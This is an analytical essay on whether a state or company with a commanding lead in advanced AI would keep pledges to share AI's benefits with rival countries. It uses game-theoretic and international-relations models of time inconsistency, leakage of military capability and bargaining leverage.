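# Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI Without Sharing the Power to Challenge Its Owner

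## What an AI leader could share, and why the choice matters to its promise

International AI benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what advanced AI produces: money, goods and services, or the use of the AI systems themselves. Promises to do this are common. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cites OpenAI's charter, whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits", and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which includes "shared benefits" as one of its three principles. Many such promises are a form of aid, while others are one side of a bargain with a rival.

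Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a bargain of this kind in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects superintelligence to bring so much military power that a lead of a year or two could decide a war, and he wants the United States and its allies to build it first, with a lead of about two years. Once it is clear that the US will win, it would offer its adversaries, including China, a guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and a share in the "peaceful benefits of superintelligence". In return, they would agree to non-proliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner thinks the adversaries would accept because they would know they had lost. He argues that Washington should prefer a deal to a standoff in which a desperate rival tries sabotage.

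A later essay in the series, *IV. The Project*, sets out fuller terms, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace (the 1950s American programme that offered civil nuclear technology abroad). The offer now extends to a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. The US shares the peaceful benefits and promises not to use superintelligence offensively against them. In return, they give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept limits on dual-use applications (those with both civil and military uses). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a related plan in June 2026, in which a coalition of democracies would share chips among themselves, deny them to adversaries, and use the benefits of membership to draw in other countries.

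Aschenbrenner leaves "peaceful benefits" almost undefined. A cancer drug presumably counts, but it is unclear whether a data centre does. The definition affects what recipients get and may affect whether they get anything. Here, "the leader" means the state with the commanding lead, or the company that has it together with its home state. A "recipient" is any state, including a possible rival, to which the leader promises a share, and that promise is a "sharing pledge".

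### Why the leader might go back on its word

The recipient gives up its AI programme early, and the benefits arrive over the years that follow. This timing is awkward for the recipient because by then the leader already has what it wanted from the deal.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A promise worth making today may no longer be worth keeping when it falls due. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem in 1977 and later won the Nobel Prize in economics, partly for that work. The prize committee's summary for the public, *Popular information* (2004), describes a government that pledges a tax cut to firms that invest. Once the firms have built their factories, the government withdraws the cut because the factories will stand anyway and it wants the revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Kydland and Prescott* (2004) gives a similar example in which a government promises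 a drugmaker a patent, then revokes it once the drug exists so that everyone can have the drug cheaply.

Each government's best move changes once the factory or the drug exists, even if the government is honest and its aims stay the same. One wanted both investment and revenue all along, and the other wanted drugs that were both new and cheap. Firms can foresee the change, so they invest less. A state that Washington asks to shelve its AI programme can likewise foresee that Washington's best move will change once the programme is shelved.

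Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* defines a policy as time-inconsistent when a future decision-maker has both the means and the motive to break the commitment. A leader with a commanding advantage has the means almost by definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how serious this problem could be for a related promise, that a dominant United States would not use AI to threaten the survival of other nations. Two of the difficulties it describes also apply to sharing.

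Patell and Guest call one difficulty the power shift problem. Whatever holds a state to its word today may not hold it after AI has multiplied its power. Other countries normally punish a promise-breaker by treating it worse in later dealings, which works only if the promise-breaker still needs them. Patell and Guest think this deterrent could become negligible for a truly dominant state, although they doubt it would disappear entirely, since a country might still prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. The other difficulty is the type shift problem. The people in charge change, and a sincere pledge by one president is weak evidence of what the next will do. The same people can also come to want different things as dominance gets closer.

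A leader therefore has the means to break its pledge, and it could have several motives, most obviously cost. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that figure in 2023. A leader might also simply not care. *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing*, published by Tech Policy Press, concludes that equity between countries barely influences decisions about sharing, which have more to do with soft-power rivalry between the US and China. Finally, politics at home or within a company may turn against the pledge. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit that could have given it away. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues note, there were reports that the company planned to abandon this structure to attract investors.

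A leader could also stop its deliveries for fear of arming a rival. Even a rich, well-meaning and politically stable leader could do this if the deliveries were making the recipient dangerous. This motive deserves the most attention because it depends far more than the others on what the leader has promised to send. An indifferent leader, for example, would care as little about sending medicines as about sending chips. The problem of cost may partly resolve itself through growth. Patell and Guest warn that if powerful AI brings massive growth, sums that look very large now might seem trivial later, so a financial penalty that would deter a government today would no longer deter it. The same growth would also make gifts easier to afford.

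Fear can't be remedied in this way. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI capabilities matter most strategically, which is when a pledge like Aschenbrenner's would fall due. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, goes further and argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If that is right, nobody should rely on a pledge that the leader could not keep without endangering itself. But the argument hardly applies to a pledge to send malaria drugs, which almost no government would regard as a matter of survival. How far a leader's pledge can be relied on therefore depends heavily on whether the things worth promising are more like the drugs or more like the chips.

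### What the leader could hand over

The options range roughly from things people use up or enjoy (consumption benefits) to things a state could use to build its own AI. Dennis and colleagues instead sort them into three categories that follow the stages of the AI business: the resources that go into developing AI, access to the finished systems, and the financial proceeds.

| Rung | What the recipient gets | Category in Dennis and colleagues |
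|---|---|---|
| Finished goods and services | Medicines, materials or machines that the leader made with AI | None of its own |
| Money | Cash transfers, aid, dividends from AI companies | Financial proceeds |
| A model as a service | Answers from a model running on the leader's computers | Access to AI systems |
| Compute | Chips, or time in a data centre | Development resources |
| Weights | A copy of a trained model | Access to AI systems |
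| Know-how | Algorithms, training methods, skilled people | Development resources |

The two schemes differ in important ways. Dennis and colleagues have no separate category for finished goods, the most natural reading of "peaceful benefits"; the closest they come is discussing AI applications built for health, farming and education. Their middle category covers both a subscription to a chatbot and a model that anyone may download. Grouping these makes sense for their purpose, which is mostly getting AI to poorer countries, because both let people use AI, but for a leader worried about a rival the two are very different.

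Compute, one of the upper rungs, is the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Dennis and colleagues call it a flexible resource because the same chips can train a new model, adapt an existing one or power a medical application. That flexibility makes compute attractive to recipients but uncomfortable for a leader to share. A leader that rents out time in its own data centres can reduce or withdraw access later, but it cannot take back chips once it has shipped them.

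Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without its maker's permission, which is why Aschenbrenner describes stealing them as taking "literally a copy of superintelligence". Dennis and colleagues observe that once a capability has spread in this form, recalling it becomes practically impossible. Yet Aschenbrenner also expects companies to keep releasing the weights of models a couple of years behind the best, and he approves because this would spread the technology's benefits. A model's age therefore matters too, and sharing old weights may be safer than sharing new chips.

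Of the things an AI leader could share, know-how may be the easiest to lose to a rival, on Aschenbrenner's account. It includes the engineering skill needed for very large training runs, which Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese laboratories already have or will develop by themselves. It also includes the model's architecture and the rules for scaling it up, which "could be conveyed in a one-hour call". Aschenbrenner attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms. If that is roughly correct, learning them could help a rival more than receiving a large shipment of hardware.

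The order of the rungs is not settled, because how dangerous a gift is depends on what the recipient already has. Dennis and colleagues stress that the resources depend on each other. A country needs engineers to make much use of chips, and it needs chips to make much use of training methods. The same shipment of chips might give a small, poor state a better weather service but give a rival with thousands of idle AI researchers the one thing it lacked.

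*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Redistribution and non-proliferation fit together fairly easily. Technology transfer is harder to reconcile with non-proliferation, at least when the recipient is a potential rival. But if technology transfer is left out, a country that receives only finished goods may fear becoming dependent on the giver.

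### When a benefit becomes power

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver, for example by giving it the weights of the most advanced models, offensive military technology, or a veto over key decisions about AI. Justen leaves room for power-sharing in some cases. If the US wanted China to stop developing very advanced AI, benefits alone might not be enough, because China could worry that the US would later go back on the deal and leave it with little in return for a major concession.

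Justen also calls the line blurry. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but it would start to look like power if the US gave another state very lucrative payments that it could never take back. Whether something counts as a benefit or as power therefore depends on its size and permanence as well as its kind.

It helps to replace the two boxes with a quantity. Let challenge capability be the means to threaten the leader's position: military strength, compute, weights, or the skill to build rival AI. *Leakage* is the fraction of a transfer's value that ends up as challenge capability in the recipient's hands. *Separability* is the degree to which a leader can share a benefit with little or no leakage. If V is the value of a transfer to the recipient and λ is its leakage, the recipient gains challenge capability worth

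$$C = \lambda V.$$

Some made-up numbers show how this handles Justen's awkward case. Suppose the leader sends chips worth $8 billion and 90% of their value leaks. The recipient gains $7.2 billion in challenge capability. Now suppose the leader sends $200 billion in cash and only 5% leaks. The recipient gains $10 billion. Cash is by far the more separable of the two, and yet the larger danger comes from the cash, simply because there is so much of it. (V has to be the worth to the recipient and not the cost to the leader. Otherwise the one-hour phone call would count as nothing.)

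Leakage can be direct, as when a recipient takes a machine apart to copy it or trains a military model on donated chips. It can also be indirect, through fungibility, the economists' term for how easily a transfer for one purpose frees resources for another. For example, free vaccines save a health ministry money, and the government can spend the savings on missiles. Dennis and colleagues count the fungibility of cash as an advantage because recipients can spend it on whatever they need most, including AI resources, but a nervous leader would see the possibility of spending it on AI as a drawback.

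Two questions follow. The first is how much leaks from each rung of the ladder, which is partly an empirical question, since states have shared reactors, satellites and large sums of money before. The second is how much the leakage affects what the leader does. This can't be predicted from a low λ alone, because a leader far enough ahead might tolerate a lot of leakage, while a frightened one might cut off harmless shipments.

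*IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard gives up one line of research in exchange. This pact can hold even where a promise of payments would not be credible, because the laggard can still threaten to resume racing if the leader cheats. Some of what a leader would call leakage may therefore be the recipient's only way to hold the leader to the deal.

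## How the spread of capability changes the leader's incentive to keep its promise

A leader that fears arming a rival worries that what it sends will make the recipient stronger, and that some years later the recipient will use that strength against it. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly without AI in mind, and their models show fairly clearly when the fear is reasonable.

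### When a partner's gain is a threat

The debate began with the question of why states cooperate. Liberal scholars held that states want to do well in absolute terms and can learn to cooperate if they expect to meet again. They usually illustrated this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives an example in which each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds, each loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat. At first glance, a leader deciding whether to honour a pledge is in the same position, with a long future of dealings to protect.

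The realist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that liberals had misunderstood how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, affects states' willingness to cooperate. Because a partner may later become an enemy, he argued, a state also has to consider its relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with the other side. In his model, a state values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner gains more, where *k* measures how much the state cares about that gap. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to one state and 40 to its partner. The first state accepts if it doesn't care about the gap, but if its *k* is 0.5, it values the deal at 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5 and refuses.

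This calculation depends entirely on the multiple, which is part of what the state wants. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) instead assumes that states care only about their own absolute gains, and varies the constraints they face, above all the cost of using force. If that cost is low enough to make fighting a real option, a state that pulls ahead can use its lead to attack, and cooperation breaks down. If the cost is too high, the same states with the same wants cooperate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* notes that economists treat firms this way. They assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit and differ only in their circumstances.

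Powell's version is more useful for a sharing pledge because it attributes a leader's alarm at a rival's gains to what the rival could do with them. A gift that is useless in a fight should therefore cause little alarm. If the alarm were simply part of the leader's character, it wouldn't much matter what the leader sent. Trade data and survey experiments can test whether real states behave this way. Powell's main assumption is that gains can become military advantage. Whether that holds for an AI leader's gifts is an open question, since some might convert easily and others hardly at all.

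The number of competitors matters too. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) models states that care about relative gains and varies the number of states. This concern impedes cooperation when there are only two states, but its effect shrinks considerably when there are more. The intuition is that a state that turns down a good deal because its partner would gain slightly more also falls behind every other state that is making deals.

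In a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states didn't depend on the disputed assumptions.

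Even if Snidal is right, his result helps an AI leader only with some recipients. If the United States makes a pledge to a hundred countries, its relations with most of them fit the many-state case, and it is unlikely to worry about what Malawi gains. Its relations with China are much closer to the two-state case, in which Snidal and Grieco agree that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation. The leader may therefore find the pledge easy to keep towards most recipients but hard to keep towards China.

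A more radical view, which the blog post takes partly from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, is that all gains are relative. On this view, states have to divide anything important enough to fight over, so more for one means less for the other. That seems right for territory and perhaps for a fixed stock of chips, but it is hard to apply to a drug formula, which the leader still has after sharing it.

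The post's other objection is more worrying for anyone relying on a pledge. If one player can eliminate the other, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no next round, and arguments from reputation depend on there being one.

### Bargaining over the means to bargain

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models negotiations over something that affects each side's future bargaining strength. Two states share a fixed amount of territory. In each round, state 1 announces a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. War is costly, and the winner permanently takes all the territory. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, so a state that cedes territory today bargains from a weaker position tomorrow. Both states know all the costs and odds.

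One might expect this game to end in war, since neither state can promise to stop making demands once it has grown stronger. Fearon shows that it doesn't, provided that power changes smoothly with territory. State 1 asks for a slice so thin that state 2 would rather lose it than fight, and then asks for another. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, state 1's share $x$ grows like this:

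$$x_t = x_{t-1} + c_2(1-\delta)^2$$

Here $c_2$ is what a war costs state 2, and $\delta$ is the weight the states put on the next round relative to the present one. If a war costs state 2 half of what the whole territory yields in a round, and $\delta$ is 0.9, each slice is 0.5% of the territory. Starting from an even split, state 1 takes the whole territory in 100 rounds without fighting.

The outcome depends on how sharply the odds respond to territory when the two sides are nearly equal. With the same costs and patience, if one percentage point of territory moves the odds by only half a point (which Fearon calls defence dominance), the slicing now stops by itself at a 60:40 division. If one point of territory moves the odds by two points (offence dominance), there is a tipping point at 45%. State 1 takes over its neighbour if it starts above that share, and if it starts below, it has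 to make repeated concessions until it has almost nothing left. Scholars usually regard offence dominance as more dangerous, although Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions.

War can become a risk again when a concession would cause a sudden, large shift in power. Fearon imagines two states separated by a river, where a state that loses its own bank can no longer defend itself. Both would be better off if state 1 could credibly promise not to exploit a foothold on state 2's side. But both know that it would exploit the foothold, so state 2 may prefer to fight now rather than concede anything. Similarly, when territory can't be divided into small pieces, a state that cares enough about the future will refuse to give up even the smallest piece available.

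An AI leader deciding whether to keep its pledge is like a state deciding whether to cede territory. Some things can be transferred gradually, such as computing time rented out a month at a time. The weights of a frontier model can't, because the recipient either has a copy or doesn't, and its position could change overnight. Releasing the weights of older models, as Aschenbrenner expects companies to do, makes the change more gradual.

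The analogy is limited because land in Fearon's game both has value and strengthens whoever holds it, so a state cannot share the value without giving up strength. An AI leader may be able to share benefits while keeping its power. It also keeps any medicine designs it shares, whereas Fearon's states divide a fixed total. The game is therefore close to a worst case for sharing, in which separability is near zero and every gift is also a loss to the giver.

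### A condition for keeping the pledge

These ideas fit into one inequality. It is a simple illustration and not a published result, and nobody has estimated the numbers that go into it. The leader keeps its pledge if

$$B \ge c + V \cdot k \cdot \lambda \cdot s$$

On the left, $B$ is what the leader gains by keeping the pledge: a good reputation, trade, the recipient's continued restraint, and perhaps the satisfaction of doing some good. $B$ also includes any power the recipient has to punish a broken pledge. On the right, $c$ is the cost of delivering, and the remaining term is the expected damage from arming a rival.

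That term has four parts. The amount shared, $s$, is the transfer's value to the recipient (written $V$ in the earlier formula for leakage). Multiplying $s$ by the leakage $\lambda$ gives the challenge capability the recipient gains, and each unit of that capability raises the chance of a successful challenge by $k$. From here on, $V$ instead stands for what the leader loses if a challenge succeeds.

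Solving for leakage gives the most that the leader will tolerate:

$$\lambda \le \frac{B-c}{V \cdot k \cdot s}$$

Suppose $B$ is 8, $c$ is 5, $V$ is 1,000 and $s$ is 5. Leaving aside the danger, the leader comes out 3 ahead by keeping its word. If $k$ is 0.002, each unit of capability adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster. The expected damage is then 1,000 × 0.002 × 5 × λ, or 10λ, so the pledge holds as long as leakage is no higher than 0.3. In a close contest, where the same unit of capability matters more, $k$ might be 0.01, which lowers the limit to 0.06. With a decisive lead and a $k$ of 0.0002, the damage can't exceed 1 even if everything leaks, so the pledge holds at any level of leakage.

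These limits are too generous because they count only one year of risk. A recipient that learns how to train better models this year will still know how in later years. If one year's transfer raises the risk equally in each of ten years, and the leader doesn't discount the future, the expected damage is ten times as large and the limits are ten times as strict.

| State of the contest | k | Most leakage the leader tolerates, one year of risk | Most leakage the leader tolerates, ten years of risk |
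|---|---|---|---|
| Close contest | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Clear lead | 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Decisive lead | 0.0002 | Any | 0.3 |

The limit therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.03, so even the decisive leader now has to consider what it sends. The assumption of ten equal years probably fits know-how better than chips, which go out of date. But the calculation covers only one year's deliveries. Under a pledge to share every year, each year's deliveries would add another decade of risk.

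The size of $V$ matters as much as $k$. Doubling $V$ halves every limit. If the leader believes its survival is at stake and sets $V$ close to infinity, only a gift with no leakage stays within the limit. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches roughly the same conclusion when it claims that no realistic commitment can outweigh survival.

The inequality leaves out some things that real leaders would consider, such as the extra military spending that a stronger rival makes necessary even if it never attacks. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arming for deterrence makes peace less valuable to the state that pays for it. This makes its neighbour less secure, and the neighbour's response then affects the first state. An AI leader would therefore have to count a larger military budget among the harms of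 leakage.

Leakage can also strengthen the leader's incentive to keep its pledge. It may raise $B$ by giving the recipient some leverage over the leader, as in Stafford and Trager's model of a technology race. The two sides could also bargain over power directly. If the recipient scraps missiles that gave it as much power as the leaked capability does, the leader is no worse off, although it would need some way to verify that the missiles were scrapped.

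### When separability matters most

Leakage affects whether a leader keeps its pledge only if the leader would keep it when nothing leaked and break it when everything did. With the numbers above, this is the case for any $k$ over 0.0006. Below that, the leader could give away model weights and still have a net gain, so it gains nothing by being selective about what it shares. If $B$ is smaller than $c$, the leader will stop sending even malaria drugs.

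Separability matters most, by arithmetic alone, in a close contest, where the limits are tightest. But a pledge like Aschenbrenner's has to be kept only once the lead is large. The difficult case is a lead that is large but not secure.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes what such a lead might look like, distinguishing "subnuclear dominance", in which AI lets a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals entirely at its mercy. Under subnuclear dominance, the leader might have AI-enabled cyberweapons and far better drones, but its rival would still have nuclear missiles that could reach its cities. $V$ is then enormous. The rival could also use whatever leaks to keep its submarines hidden and its launchers mobile. Fearon's results are similar. If two states are equally good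 at turning resources into military power, his bargains break down when power is moderately out of balance, but peace holds when it is roughly equal or extremely unbalanced.

Some weapons could keep $k$ high however far ahead the leader is. In Fearon's terms, $k$ resembles the slope of the curve relating resources to the odds of winning, measured at the recipient's position. Under offence dominance, that curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a very weak recipient gains little from a bit more capability. Under defence dominance, the curve is flat in the middle and steep at the ends, so a little help can greatly improve the prospects of a state that has almost nothing.

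A bigger lead may not always be a safer one. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about AI that helps people engineer bioweapons, and about a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A recipient with a thousandth of the leader's computing power might need only one working design for such a weapon. Adding more data centres does little to lower $k$ for these weapons, so the leader has to pay attention to what leaks as well as how much.

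The leader's incentive also depends on what it wants. A small deterrent may let a weak state refuse the leader's orders without giving it any chance of replacing the leader. A leader that only wants to be safe could accept that, but one that wants to be obeyed would count it as a loss, and so would have a higher $V$ and a stronger reason to break the pledge.

### Leads that fade and leads that grow

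So far $k$ has been constant, which is unrealistic because rivals catch up or fall further behind. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models both possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AGI), treated here as AI that can fully replace human labour. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it.

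These gaps can reinforce one another. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Other forces narrow the gaps between the blocs, chiefly the spread of technology from leader to follower and the slowness of investment. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations across wide ranges of assumptions and found two robust patterns. Either the equalising forces are stronger and the early lead fades, or feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, is enough to produce this advantage, but ordinary reinvestment can too.

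For a sharing pledge, whether a lead is growing or shrinking may matter more than its size today. Suppose a leader's position looks decisive, with a $k$ of 0.0002, but its rival is catching up so that $k$ rises by half every year. By the tenth year $k$ is nearly 0.008, not far from a close contest. Given the total risk over the decade, this leader can tolerate leakage of only about 0.026. A second leader starts with a $k$ of 0.002, ten times as high, but its lead is growing so that $k$ halves every year. It can tolerate leakage of about 0.15, so it can be more generous even though it looks weaker at the start.

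Sytsma also finds that a follower gets much better returns from acting while the gap is still small. This suggests that capability leaked early in a lead helps the recipient most and harms the leader most. A follower can delay or avoid dominance built on a loop of use and reinvestment, but an intelligence explosion is generally hard to stop once it is under way. A leader that relies on reinvestment should therefore presumably be more careful about exporting hardware and training methods, since a follower would need them to break the loop. Exporting them would also speed up the spread of technology, which is one of the forces that erode leads.

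These results warrant caution. Sytsma assumes that the AI works reliably and that nobody loses control of it, and offers the results as patterns rather than forecasts. The model also measures income, whereas $k$ concerns the chance of a successful challenge. Sytsma's threshold for extreme cases is a hundredfold income gap, which would surely decide a contest in shipbuilding but might not decide one in pathogens.

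### Does a dominant leader have anything to fear?

A sceptic could reply that most of this worry is misplaced, because the leader has to keep its pledge once it has won, and a state that has truly won need not fear a shipment of chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The sceptic is right about the arithmetic, since the expected damage approaches zero as $k$ does, and leakage then stops mattering.

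But the example kept $B$ at 8 in every row, and dominance may well shrink it, partly through the power shift that Patell and Guest describe. Before victory, part of a pledge's value to the leader is protection from sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states that fear a rival's monopoly to consider cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, and a believable promise to share gives them less reason to attack. Once nobody can carry out such an attack, the leader no longer needs that protection. If $B$ drops from 8 to 4 while the cost stays at 5, the leader stops all deliveries, including medicines. A completely dominant leader would no longer have fear as a motive for breaking its pledge, but it could still break it out of indifference.

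The sceptic also assumes that the leader knows it has won. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. China did not test its first bomb until 1964, and the United States was ahead by almost any measure, but it still worried about a few Chinese warheads. AI leads may be harder to judge than nuclear ones. Sytsma warns that governments could overreact to a lead that would have faded, or miss the moment when one becomes permanent, and advises them to watch how fast AI use, hardware investment and learning from use are growing instead of waiting for capability milestones.

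In the inequality, a small doubt about whether the lead is decisive greatly reduces the leakage the leader will tolerate. Suppose the leader is 90% sure that its lead is decisive, with a $k$ of 0.0002, but sees a 10% chance that the contest is close, with a $k$ of 0.01. Its average $k$ is about 0.0012, nearly six times the value it thinks most likely. Over one year it tolerates leakage of about 0.5, whereas without the doubt it would have tolerated any amount. Over ten years it tolerates only about 0.05. Officials whose job is to imagine the worst could easily put the chance of a close contest above 10%.

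Such doubts matter much less for a gift that hardly leaks. At a leakage of 0.02, the pledge holds in every case in the table except ten years of close contest, and it also holds when a decisive lead slips away over a decade. A leader sharing something that harmless could keep its promise without first working out how secure its position is. If it shared chips that leak 90% of their value, it would have to be right about both its current lead and the next ten years.

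## Why sharing only consumption leaves the recipient without leverage

A gift with almost no leakage is safe for the leader, but it leaves the recipient with no way to retaliate if deliveries stop. Suppose a state has closed its AI laboratories in exchange for medicines. If the medicines stop coming, it can complain or try to reopen the laboratories. The further AI has advanced since they closed, the less seriously the leader will take the threat of reopening them.

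Stafford and Trager's race model shows in detail how this weakens a bargain based on payments. They mark the paper as a preliminary draft, and some of its results come from numerical computation, but it is the strongest theoretical argument against relying on harmless gifts.

### A race in which the leader can share

Two states, a leader and a laggard, play a game with an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, measured in units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which yields a new unit with some fixed probability. A state achieves "transformative AI" when its stock reaches a level that neither side knows in advance. The first state to get there gains a benefit in every later period, and the other suffers a loss in each. Research can also cause accidents, which harm both states whichever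 one was responsible.

At the end of a period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard. The laggard runs no accident risk in using this knowledge, because the leader has already tried it out. Sharing halves the leader's benefit from that knowledge, since the leader gets the full benefit only from what it alone knows.

Under this bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one unit of older knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both abandon the deal permanently. As long as the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without having to develop it. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

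The leader in this bargain never loses any of its lead, even though leakage is close to total. Leakage is that high because the knowledge the leader shares counts towards the same threshold that both sides want to reach.

### Why payments unravel

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but this can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that the laggard would stop racing on its own once it was six units behind. The gap is now three units, and the leader offers a yearly payment. Because the leader keeps its knowledge to itself, every discovery widens the gap by one unit.

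Once the leader is six discoveries ahead, it stops paying, because the laggard would stay out of the race anyway. At five, the laggard knows that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it does better to start racing while it still has some chance. The leader foresees this and won't pay at five either, because paying wouldn't stop the laggard from racing. Payments now end at five, so the same reasoning applies at four, then at three, and so on back to the first day, when the laggard turns down the offer.

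Stafford and Trager find that payments fail and shared knowledge works when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. The speed matters because the laggard can use it to estimate roughly when the payments will stop. If the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, the next one arrives after two and a half periods on average. With a 2% chance, it takes fifty, so a laggard one discovery from the cut-off might reasonably accept the payments. The model also has cases where both kinds of deal work, and others where only payments do.

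A lump sum avoids the problem of the leader stopping early, but it creates the opposite one. Once the laggard has the money, it can carry on racing, and no court can make it stop. (Stafford and Trager argue this point in words and don't model it.)

Shared knowledge avoids both difficulties because the gap doesn't grow. If the leader reneges in year twenty, the laggard resumes the race as far behind as it was in year one. A laggard that had received pills and machinery would resume from where it stopped, while the leader would be twenty years further on. Stafford and Trager mention access to AI through a controlled service as another way to compensate the laggard without teaching it how the technology works. Most of what people mean by "peaceful benefits" would presumably have the same effect as the payments.

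### How far behind the recipient can be

In the model, a race is easiest to avoid when one side is hopelessly behind, if basic AI advances aren't worth much by themselves. The laggard then gives up, and the leader shares nothing because it has no need to. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* describes a similar effect, in which states that learn they are far behind may cede the prize.

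If basic advances are worth more, even a distant laggard keeps researching, and a deal may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's computed examples, a deal works only at a gap of two units. At one unit, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and at three or more, the leader would rather race because it will probably win anyway. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach because the leader then worries about more distant rivals. When Stafford and Trager cut the loss from coming second from 4 to 1 per period, with research costing 1 per period, the deal fails at every gap.

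One exception helps weak states. If accidents would be harmful enough, the leader will share however far behind the laggard is, just to stop it from experimenting. The laggard's leverage then comes from the accidents it could cause and depends little on its chance of winning. But this threat may not be credible. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

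Most countries are so far behind in AI that nobody would offer them anything in return for restraint, and a little more know-how wouldn't change that. They therefore have no leverage to lose by accepting a promise of medicines. The problem mainly affects near rivals such as China, whose restraint is valuable enough to bargain for.

### Breaches that nobody can see

Both sides might cheat in secret. Stafford and Trager test each possibility by making one side unable to monitor the other at all.

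A laggard that can do research in secret can keep receiving the leader's technology while trying to overtake the leader. Openly using its own discoveries would expose this research, as would an accident. For some parameter values in the model, the laggard benefits from cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others, the deal holds without inspections, for example when transformative AI is far enough away that secret research isn't worthwhile.

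When the leader can hide its discoveries, the laggard can't demand one unit for each discovery. Stafford and Trager instead have the leader hand over a unit at fixed intervals, and a missed delivery ends the deal. This can work too, but an honest leader may have nothing new to hand over after a run of bad luck, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models rival AI firms that agree to slow down but detect each other's cheating only after a delay. A firm that cheats gains a lasting lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed speed. If the agreed speed is half of full speed and a breach goes undetected for a year, the cheating firm ends up six months ahead. If the risk of disaster is moderate, the agreement holds only when the delay is short enough, and if the risk is very low, even a tiny delay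 makes it fail.

A state that receives consumption benefits can notice a breach quickly, since its health ministry knows within days that medicines haven't arrived. But noticing the breach is of little use if the state can't do anything about it.

### The dilemma

It is therefore hard for a leader to share benefits in a way that is safe for itself and also lets the recipient enforce the leader's promise. To punish a breach, the recipient would need much the same know-how that the leader is afraid to share.

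A recipient can become more dangerous to the leader without gaining leverage, though. Leaked know-how gives the leader a reason to keep its word only if the recipient refrains from using it to build a rival AI while the deliveries continue. If the recipient would build one anyway, the leader faces a new threat but has no added reason to keep its word. So a transfer that might strengthen a pledge to a cautious state could undermine the same pledge to an ambitious one.

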